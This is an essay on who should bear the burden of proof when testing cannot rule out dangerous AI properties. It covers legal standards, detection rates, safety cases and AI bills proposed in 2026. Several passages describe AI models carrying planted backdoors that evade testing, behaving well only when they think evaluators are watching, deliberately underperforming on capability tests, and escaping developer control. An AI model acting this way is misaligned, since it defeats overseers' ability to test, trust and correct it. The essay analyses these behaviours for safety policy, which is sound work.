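# Who should bear the burden of proof for AI model properties that can be shown present but not absent

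## Burdens of proof and properties that testing cannot exclude

The burden of proof is the legal rule that decides which side must establish a disputed fact, and so which side loses if neither can. It matters for AI because some properties of AI models are fairly easy to confirm once someone finds them but very hard to rule out. Suppose a company wants to sell a language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to produce more of it, and a regulator suspects that the model could talk a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company's testers ask the model 3,000 questions meant to bring out that kind of help and get none. The regulator's staff try for two weeks and also get none. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or ruled out that a better question would work, so whether it goes on sale depends on who bears the burden of proof.

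More testing may not settle whether a model has a dangerous property. The outcome then depends on a rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and there are four main candidates. The developer might have to show that the model is safe, or the government that it is dangerous. The law might presume danger from a stated fact, such as the size of the training run, and let the developer rebut the presumption with evidence. Or it might treat the property as present from the start and require safeguards. How much the choice matters depends on what a burden of proof does and on how strongly a clean test suggests that the property is absent.

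### Two burdens and a standard

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) separates them. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince whoever decides, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The *Glossary of legal terms* from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, lists the same pair. The duties can fall on different parties. For example, a law could require a company to hand over all its test results but leave the regulator to convince a court that the model is dangerous.

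*Greenwich Collieries* was itself about ties. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. He won them under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which favored the claimant when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court struck down the rule. The statute that governs procedure in US federal agencies puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule or order, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Court read "burden of proof" there to mean the burden of persuasion, so a tie now went against the miner.

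Before *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the same judge had ruled for each side in turn. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted a Maryland school district to pay for his private schooling. The judge first held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a higher court moved the burden to the district, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief, and remarked that "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise".

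The burden of persuasion decides only inconclusive cases. If a tester gets a working virus protocol out of the model, it makes no difference who bore the burden. How many cases are inconclusive depends on the *standard of proof*, which is how convincing the evidence must be. USLegal's *Burden of Persuasion Law and Legal Definition* gives the usual standard for a civil plaintiff as a "preponderance of the evidence", roughly more likely than not, and for a criminal prosecutor as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. With a preponderance standard, the burden decides little besides actual ties. With a strict one, the party bearing the burden also loses a wide range of cases in which the evidence favors it, such as a prosecution that has shown guilt to be only 80% likely.

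So we can infer little about AI from the rarity of ties in disputes over schooling. LexPlug's case brief *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* notes that preponderance is also the ordinary standard under the agency statute. But a legislature worried about pandemics could well require more than "probably harmless", and inconclusive evidence would then be normal.

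Under the American default, if models may be sold without a licence and the regulator wants an order to stop the sale of one, the regulator is the proponent and presumably has to persuade. If selling a model requires a licence, the company is the proponent because it is asking for the order. A legislature can therefore allocate the burden just by choosing whether to require a licence.

### One example against every possible input

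A single example proves that some input can elicit dangerous help from a model. The opposite claim, that no input can, covers every possible input, so 3,000 failed attempts to find an example do not prove it, because the remaining inputs are still untested.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper emphasized this asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with the statement "unicorns exist". Failing to see a unicorn in one place doesn't establish that there are none elsewhere, so no one can definitively show the statement false. The regulator's suspicion has the same form, which leaves the company arguing against a claim that no observation can refute. This is awkward for the regulator too, because a suspicion that no test result could refute is a poor ground for banning a product.

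Prompts, unlike places in the universe, are finite in number because a model accepts only so much text at once, so in principle someone could try them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered trying every input to a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample, and a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that people can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

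Testing every possible input is far less feasible for a language model than for the multiplier. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts that are just 100 tokens long.

Dijkstra's line is a little too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing can prove a function correct if its inputs are few enough to try them all, and it always rules out bugs on the inputs that were tried. For example, a company that limited customers to forty fixed questions and stored one answer to each could check every answer, but its product would lose most of what makes a language model worth buying.

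Dijkstra's own solution was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. If programmers give a program a structure they can follow, they can reason about all its inputs together. But training, not a programmer, sets a model's billions of internal numbers, and researchers can so far interpret them only partly.

Prompts are only some of the inputs that matter. A model that fails at a task on its own may manage it with a search engine or a laboratory database, and someone who holds a copy of the model can train it further. Such efforts to bring out what a model can do are called *elicitation*. If the law puts no limit on elicitation, the company's claim that its model gives no dangerous help is false, not just hard to prove, since with enough further training on the right material somebody could presumably teach almost any large model almost anything. A sensible version of the claim would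 say that the model gives no dangerous help to a person with a specified level of skill, money and data. That claim could be true, although the company still couldn't test everything such a person might try.

### Knowledge, backdoors and goals

Three properties give rise to most of the difficulty, and they differ in what it takes to show that a model has them.

*Hazardous knowledge* is information or skill in a model that would materially help someone cause severe harm. To demonstrate it, a tester needs a prompt, the model's answer, and an expert who can confirm that the answer is right and that the person asking could not easily have found it elsewhere. A confident recipe that would fail in the laboratory doesn't count, and neither does a paragraph from a textbook. A refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may still provide it when somebody words the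 request differently.

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a model might write sound computer code unless the request contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it adds a security flaw. A tester can demonstrate this behaviour by running the same requests several times with and without the phrase, and showing that the flaw appears only with it. This doesn't establish whether anyone planted the behaviour on purpose. Proving intent may take other evidence, such as doctored training data, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a sale may not need that proof.

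A *latent goal* is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour without being stated or visible in ordinary use. For example, a shopping assistant might seem neutral but steer people towards one manufacturer. One odd recommendation is weak evidence of such a goal, because it might be a mistake or the product might be good. To demonstrate the goal convincingly, a tester would need to find a pattern across quite different situations that the supposed aim predicts and more ordinary explanations don't. Ideally, the tester would also change the situation so that the aim required different behaviour, and check whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

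The idea that a property can be shown present but not absent therefore fits hazardous knowledge and backdoors better than it fits goals. Showing that a model has a latent goal means accumulating evidence, which a developer could dispute at length. Still, enough evidence of the right kind would settle that the model steers customers to one manufacturer, but no amount of ordinary good behaviour would rule out a hidden aim.

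### What a clean record is worth

Testing can provide evidence that a property is absent, even though it cannot prove it. A thorough search that finds nothing should make anyone less suspicious, and people who certify farm animals as free of disease have worked for decades on the question of how much less.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that to prove a country free of an infection, vets would need to use a perfect test on every animal. They have no perfect test and cannot test every animal. They therefore start by assuming that the infection is present at some low prevalence fixed in advance, and calculate how likely their surveillance would be to miss it. They reject that hypothesis and accept that the country is free only if this probability is small enough. In effect, this method places a burden of persuasion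 on the country that claims to be free and sets a numerical standard of proof.

European law on scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, made a similar change. The term "negligible risk" replaced "scrapie-free" as a description of countries, according to Di Piazza, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*. To qualify, a country must report no case for seven years, and in each of those years must test enough animals to be 95% confident of detecting the disease if more than 0.1% of animals carried it.

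The *rule of three* is the simplest way to put a number on a clean record. Suppose each trial fails with probability q, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that leaves this chance at 5% or more solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which for small q gives q ≈ 3/n. So after n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 clean trials, the ceiling is 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Drug-safety specialists also use it, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the ceiling can, paradoxically, make a side effect that nobody observed in the trials look more common than it is. This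 can happen because the ceiling is only an upper limit, and it is very loose when the trial is small.

Applied to the company's 3,000 questions, the rule supports the conclusion that fewer than one in a thousand similar questions would get dangerous help from the model. A popular model might receive a million such questions a day, so this limit would still allow up to a thousand failures daily. But the figure is informative, and more testing would improve it.

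Much depends on the phrase "like these". The trials have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question come closer to being a single trial. The testers also have to notice a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The Czech application shows why thoroughness matters, because the clean results alone could not show how well the laboratory test detected infection. The country planned to go on testing about 3,000 animals a year, which was enough if the test performed in the field as it had in official evaluations. Di Piazza and colleagues calculated that if it caught only half of infected animals, as studies of infected goat herds suggested, the country had fallen short in seven of the eight years from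 2015 to 2022.

A worse problem for AI is that the rule of three limits only the share of inputs that cause a failure, and somebody who wants a failure needs just one such input. Unlike a case of scrapie, an AI failure can be designed to escape testing. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a random string of twelve letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so testers who tried 3,000 at random would have roughly one chance in 30 trillion of finding the trigger. They could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1%, yet the person who planted the backdoor could make the model fail every time. Hazardous knowledge poses a milder form of the problem, since people who want it will try different wordings and share the ones that work.

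### The detection rate

Against an adversary, testers have to search as an adversary would, and the relevant measure is the detection rate of the whole search. The *detection rate*, s, is the chance that a test finds the property in a model that has it, where a "test" can be an entire campaign, with all its prompts, tools and further training. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the property. Assume also that the test never raises a false alarm, which is reasonable if experts check every apparent find. Meletis and colleagues make the same assumption about tests for disease, for the same reason.

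Now picture 1,000 models, of which 50 have the property, so that p is 5%. A test with a detection rate of 80% finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. The other 950 models pass because there is nothing to find. That makes 960 clean results, 10 of them wrong, and the probability that a model with a clean result has the property is 10/960, or about 1%. In general it is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, usually rearranged to give the probability that the disease is absent. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies it to Danish dairy herds. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies it to wild polio in Nigeria, where the researchers assumed a very low prevalence because declaring elimination too early would have done great damage.

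A few values show how the formula behaves.

| Probability before the test | After a clean test, s = 20% | After a clean test, s = 80% | After a clean test, s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 1.0% |

A clean result from a weak test barely changes the probability that the property is present, however many questions the test contains. The probability never reaches zero unless s is exactly 100%, which expresses numerically the asymmetry between showing presence and showing absence. Repeated tests help only if they can fail in different ways. A second test with an 80% detection rate would lower the 1% probability to about 0.2% if its misses were independent of the first test's. If both teams work from the same list of prompts, the second clean result adds almost no evidence.

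The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. To estimate s, researchers can deliberately plant a property in some models and count how often testers find it, but the result applies to the model on sale only to the extent that the planted property resembles whatever that model might contain. To estimate p, they rely mostly on judgement. The scrapie analysts had much better data, including surveillance records for more than three million sheep and goats across Europe, and they still complained that nobody knew how well the approved tests worked in the field.

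The burden of persuasion can decide the case when the company and the regulator disagree about the testing. Suppose they agree that p was 5%, but the company puts the detection rate at 80% and the regulator at 20%, and neither can prove it. The chance that the model has the property is then between 1% and 4%. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the company wins on either figure, whether the regulator has to prove the property present or the company has to prove it absent. But suppose the law allows the sale only if the chance is below 2%. The outcome then depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows, so whichever side has to establish it will lose.

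## The view that developers must show a model is safe

In *Shifting the burden of proof* (April 2023), the policy researcher Akash Wasil wrote that some people who test language models for dangerous abilities saw it as their job to find evidence of danger, and assumed a model was safe if they found none. He called this "the wrong norm to adopt" and argued that companies should have to prove their models safe. Under his proposal, the company with 3,000 clean test answers would have to explain why 3,000 are enough before it could start selling, instead of being free to sell once the tests came back clean.

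In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a proposal for regulators. A company that wants to develop or deploy a high-risk AI system would have to present evidence that certain risks stay below limits the regulator has set. If the evidence didn't convince the regulator, the company couldn't go ahead, even if the regulator had found nothing wrong. The company would therefore bear both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

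### Reasons for choosing the developer

The developer knows far more about its model than anyone else does, including what went into the training data, how the model behaved at each stage of training, and which tests its staff ran, even those they abandoned. The International Court of Justice faced a similar imbalance in 1995, when New Zealand tried to stop France from testing nuclear weapons beneath Pacific atolls. The Court dismissed the request, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He pointed out that a country complaining of irreversible damage may be unable to prove it, because the country threatening the damage holds most of the information. He argued that the law cannot protect the environment unless it addresses that difficulty.

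AI regulators may end up in New Zealand's position. At a parliamentary hearing on November 30, 2026, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that the AI company Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Companies can have good reasons for redactions, such as keeping attack methods secret, but outsiders can't easily check whether a given redaction is justified.

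Developers can also test more cheaply than anyone else. They already have the model, the computers to run it and the staff who built it, and they can test during training. A regulator would have to duplicate much of this. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights applied similar reasoning to liability. The committee complained that large AI developers pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot risks. It wanted responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm.

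Another argument is that the company earns money from the release and creates the risk, while the people who might die in an epidemic have not agreed to that risk. Wasil and colleagues argue that industries with a mature approach to serious risks, such as nuclear power and aviation, already put the burden on the developer or manufacturer. Even makers of infant cribs often have to supply evidence of safety.

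These reasons support different conclusions. The developer has the information and can test cheaply, which is a good reason to give it the burden of production. To justify giving it the burden of persuasion as well, an advocate has to say who should lose if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The fact that the developer created the risk and profits from it bears directly on this, but it isn't decisive, because the developer's customers also lose if a harmless model stays off the market.

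The information argument gives some further support to putting the burden of persuasion on the company. A regulator can only demand records that it knows about. If the company has to persuade the regulator, gaps in the evidence count against the company, so it has a reason to fill them without being asked.

### A limit on risk in place of certainty

In *Shifting the burden of proof*, Wasil asked what evidence would show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a model is safe, and conceded that nobody had a concrete answer. He mentioned one possible answer, that researchers might come to understand all or nearly all of how a model makes its decisions and why it gives particular outputs for particular inputs. No developer could do that in 2023, so a regulator who took that standard literally would have had to ban every large model.

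One reader of the version titled *Reframing the burden of proof* suggested the phrase "burden of evidence" instead. The reader expected that, in practice, a company would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into red teaming (attacking its own model to find faults) and had found no problems. Companies can meet that demand, but it gives up most of what Wasil wanted, because a report of no problems would again be enough for release, with the company's testers replacing the outside ones.

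A regulator who can't get real proof may also accept something that only looks like it. This might be a document so long that only the largest companies can afford to write it, or a rigorous demonstration of something minor, such as that the model never prints a particular insult.

*Affirmative safety* offers a better answer, which is to set an explicit standard short of certainty. The regulator would list the kinds of disaster it worries about and set an acceptable probability for each. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as illustrations, 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. The approach resembles the regulation of nuclear reactors, whose designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

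A developer could meet such a limit with an imperfect test. Suppose that before testing there was a 5% chance that the model knew enough to talk a novice through making a dangerous virus. As calculated earlier, a clean result from a test with an 80% detection rate lowers that chance to about 1%. Suppose also that if the model does have the knowledge, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause a global disaster while the model is on sale. The overall risk is then 1% of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 100,000, which is right at the limit. If the company also monitored its users and stopped nine out of ten people who would have succeeded, the risk would fall to about 1 in a million.

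So the rule would not necessarily ban all models, but the calculation relies on a figure of 1 in 1,000 that I had to invent for the example.

Nuclear engineers can use long records of pump and valve failures to estimate how often a core will fail, but nobody has records like that for AI-assisted attacks. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit.

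A limit on risk also leaves open the standard of proof. Suppose a company shows a 51% chance that the risk is below the limit, but there is a 49% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The company would meet a "more likely than not" standard, even though the average risk across the two possibilities is about 1 in 2,000, roughly fifty times the limit. A regulator can avoid this by applying the limit to the average risk or by requiring much more than 51% confidence.

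Wasil and colleagues would accept several kinds of evidence. *Behavioural* evidence comes from the model's outputs, and is stronger when the tests are numerous, varied and hostile. *Developmental* evidence comes from how the developer built the model. Ideally, it would include a mathematical guarantee, but few such guarantees existed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The proposal also covers aspects of the company such as its information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

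*Cognitive* evidence, about what happens inside the model, matters most for latent goals, since a model could behave well only because it expects someone to be watching. Wasil and colleagues suggest an exercise to test whether a developer's tools can detect this. Researchers train one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only when it thinks an evaluator is watching. The developer must tell the two apart using only cases in which their outputs are identical. A harder version uses 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. The exercise would measure a detection rate, one of the numbers the regulator most needs, at least for the kind of deception the researchers planted.

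### The four parts of a safety case

A regulator who receives all this evidence still needs to know why it shows that the system is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies traditionally showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to examine the dangers of their own systems thoroughly. Safety cases made companies responsible for that examination. The developer writes the case, somebody inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

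Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch what each might contain for a frontier model.

The *objectives* define "safe enough". In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10 million per year. An objective has to concern an outcome like this one. Showing that the developer used the best available tests isn't enough, because those tests might be poor.

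The *scope* sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including what the model is, who can use it and what safeguards surround it. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model through the company's servers, and an AI assistant flags suspected rule violations to staff. The scope also allows for improvement after release, because users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. The sketch leaves a buffer for a year of such progress and for some further training. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

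The *evidence* includes test results and reports from outside red teams, along with the methods behind them. It also includes expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, and forecasts of how much the model might improve.

The *arguments* connect the evidence to the objectives. They distinguish a safety case from a folder of test results and from a *safety framework*, a company's general policy for managing the risks of all its frontier models. A company can follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework sets the wrong danger thresholds. In a safety case, the company has to defend the thresholds as well.

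Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing case that it is safe, which amounts to a burden of persuasion. Who has to be convinced depends on the setting. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. If the decision-makers are the company's own directors, the company only has to persuade itself, even though the document could be identical to one written for a regulator with the power to refuse.

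### From "we did not find it" to "it is not there"

The simplest argument for a model's safety is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues use this "inability argument" in their sketch. Applied to the model suspected of helping novices make viruses, it might run as follows, with each claim resting on the ones below it:

1. Within the stated scope, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year.
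2. The model could cause such an event only in a few known ways, one of which is helping a novice make a dangerous virus.
3. To give that help, it would need certain abilities, such as working out why a laboratory step had failed and how to put it right.
4. The model does not have those abilities, and would not gain them from a year of better prompting and tools or from the further training that the scope allows for.
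5. Skilled testers, using good tools and a version of the model trained not to refuse, tried to bring out those abilities and failed.

When a developer reports that testers did not find a property in a model, other people can check that result by reading the logs or repeating the work. To conclude that the model lacks the property, the developer must also show that the testers' detection rate was high, meaning that they would probably have found the property if it were there. This further claim is easy to leave out.

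The developer could support this by training another model to have the abilities and checking that the same testers find them. If the testers miss them, the developer's case fails at this step, however many questions they asked. Even if the testers find them, the real model might underperform on purpose, and the tests would then measure its effort rather than its abilities.

To support the claim about a year of improvement, the developer has to extrapolate from how much new prompting methods helped earlier models, because testers can't try methods that nobody has invented yet.

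Near the top of the argument, the developer makes a second claim of absence, that the model could cause a catastrophe only in certain known ways. The evidence is a list that experts produced, which would omit any danger that none of them thought of. Testing the model for the listed abilities does not show that the list is complete.

Writing the argument out shows a reviewer which steps to challenge, though it doesn't make any of them stronger. A reader of an ordinary test report may infer "the model can't" from "the testers failed" without noticing. In a safety case, the developer has to state that the model can't and give reasons for it.

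An inability argument avoids the need to prove what a model's latent goals are, because those goals matter little to catastrophic risk if the model can't cause a catastrophe. But the argument stops working as models improve. For models with more dangerous abilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. They also say that in 2024 nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of such models.

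### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A person whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for reasons to think so. Critics of safety cases, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, have long worried about this, and a British military accident supports their concern. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years.

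The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people responsible had wasted it. They assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and left a large share of the hazards unresolved.

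The Nimrod team mistakenly treated a clean record over thirty years of flying as proof that the danger was absent. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman making the same point about the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle had come back each time. Feynman wrote that this was "no guarantee" for the next flight unless the engineers completely understood the problem.

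The usual reply is that someone independent should challenge the case. Buhl and colleagues recommend third-party review and note that an explicit argument makes weaknesses easier for a reviewer to find. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) seems to assume a similar challenge, since it defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments".

However, the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which according to Haddon-Cave endorsed BAE's work without having read BAE's reports. So appointing an independent reviewer is not enough. The reviewer needs access to the model and enough time to test it, and should lose nothing by reporting bad news. It would also help to ask the reviewer for something specific, such as the best argument that the model is dangerous, because signing off on somebody else's document is too easy.

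Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases make systems safer, and that most practitioners think they do. The practitioners may be right, but they write and review safety cases for a living, which could bias their judgment.

### Proposals and practice in 2026

British law does not yet require developers to show that their frontier models are safe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The committee warns that this arrangement guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action if the Institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Assigning a burden of persuasion would settle such disagreements,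 but without one, and without a power to halt deployment, the company's view prevails.

The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Another is that nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. That gap probably needs fixing first, because a developer can't show that a risk is low enough until somebody has decided what level is acceptable. The committee would leave that decision to the government, accountable to Parliament, much as Wasil and colleagues would leave it to regulators. It also wants independent verification of companies' claims.

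Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, accepted part of this view at the hearing on November 30. Two of the four principles he set out, according to Byrne's transcript, concern evidence. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, possibly from inside the companies. As Burnham stated them, these principles require developers to produce evidence and let others examine it, but they don't make a release depend on what the experts conclude.

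U.S. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). The bill would require approval before release. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called for a law to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

If a developer had to apply for approval, it would ordinarily bear the burden of persuasion under the rule in *Greenwich Collieries*. The standard of proof matters just as much. If Congress required approval but did not say how convincing the evidence must be, the developer would presumably have to show only that the model is more likely than not to be safe. That would be a remarkably low standard for a model that might help cause a pandemic, unless "safe" were defined strictly, for example as a risk below 1 in 100,000.

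The US executive branch already reviews some models before release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the federal government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before they went on sale. The agreements were voluntary and let federal testers look for dangers, but they did not require either company to convince anyone that its model was safe. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. This duty would give officials more information, but it is only a burden of production.

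The companies have not taken on the whole burden of proof. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 describe safety cases as an aspiration, so the company can still release a model without one.

One difficulty is that the methods are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's published blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It also said the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence but does not state their prerequisites. Wasil had made much the same point about evidence of safety three years earlier. If a law demanded such evidence before anyone knew how to produce it, regulators would have to either refuse every model or accept weak evidence. A law could avoid that choice by setting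 the limits first, paying for work on detection rates, and then phasing in the burden of proof, but models would continue to reach the market in the meantime.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. With a power to block but no approval requirement, the government, rather than the developer, would ordinarily have to show that a model is unsafe, so a model that nobody can prove safe or unsafe could go on sale.

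## The view that the government must show a model is dangerous

If the government bears the burden of persuasion, a model can be sold if nobody can prove it safe or dangerous. People can defend that result without believing such models are harmless. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should first make a compelling case that it would do serious harm.

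### Reasons for choosing the government

The most familiar reason for this view is that nobody can prove a negative, so the law shouldn't ask companies to. This argument would be decisive against a law that demanded certainty, but it is much weaker against a limit on risk like the one Wasil and colleagues propose, because a company could meet that limit with an imperfect test.

A better argument is that an official who suspects a backdoor can think of a new possible trigger in a minute, while the company may need days to test it. Setting a limit on acceptable risk doesn't fully protect the company, because whether the model meets the limit depends partly on how likely the backdoor seemed before testing. A clean result from a test that detects 80% of backdoors would reassure an official who first put the probability at 5%, but one who started at 50% would still put it at 17%. The company may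 have no practical way to bring that figure below the limit with more tests. An official who has to persuade a judge needs a reason for the 50%, such as a doctored file in the training data.

American courts have long worried about officials who can forbid things in advance. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect it. The Court put the burden on the censor partly because someone whose job is to censor may be less receptive than a judge to arguments for free expression.

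Lawyers disagree about whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but the point about officials applies either way. The public will blame a regulator for an AI disaster, but hardly anyone will blame it for a useful model that was never released.

AI companies also have a recent example to worry about. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the White House, concerned about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, used export control law to order the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users to avoid the risk of breaking the order. The company was also in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Even if the officials were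 right about the danger, others could use the same power for bad reasons, because officials don't have to give a judge their reasons first.

Finally, delay causes harm. Of the 1,000 models imagined earlier, 950 lacked the dangerous property. A rule that kept every model off the market until somebody had ruled the property out would block these 950 along with the other 50. Some of the 950 might find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals would stay open to attack until those models were released. This is a good reason to count the harm of blocking models, but it doesn't show that this harm is larger than the harm from the 50.

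### Anthropic's draft bill

One of the most detailed attempts to write this view into an AI law came from Anthropic, a company that the law would bind. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The company had called in June for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026), and the draft turned part of its proposal into legislative language.

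Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and make its case there.

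Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Judges who review a federal agency's technical findings often ask only whether they are reasonable. Here the judge would decide independently whether the model was dangerous, and would give no more weight to the department's experts than to the company's. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public.

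The department would get some help, because the largest developers would have to hire independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found. The developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days and publish safety frameworks. The draft therefore gives developers much of the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the government.

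In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Chen Yuli (2026) points out that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's conditions. This is only a limited criticism of the draft, since the power is meant for catastrophes and AI was not yet known publicly to have caused one. However, it means nobody can check the conditions against a case that everyone agrees the government should have won.

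### A backdoor that nobody has triggered

Suppose many electricity companies use a model to write control software. The model's developer discovers that a former contractor, who has since joined a criminal hacking group, added several hundred files to the training data and later deleted them. Nobody knows what the files contained, but they might have trained the model to insert a security flaw whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. An evaluator tries thousands of phrases, finds nothing, and reports the matter to the Commerce Department, which asks a court to block the model.

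The department could probably satisfy some of the conditions. If the backdoor exists and does what the department fears, the risk is a cyberattack. A long regional blackout could easily cost more than $1 billion. The contractor's new job makes the danger foreseeable.

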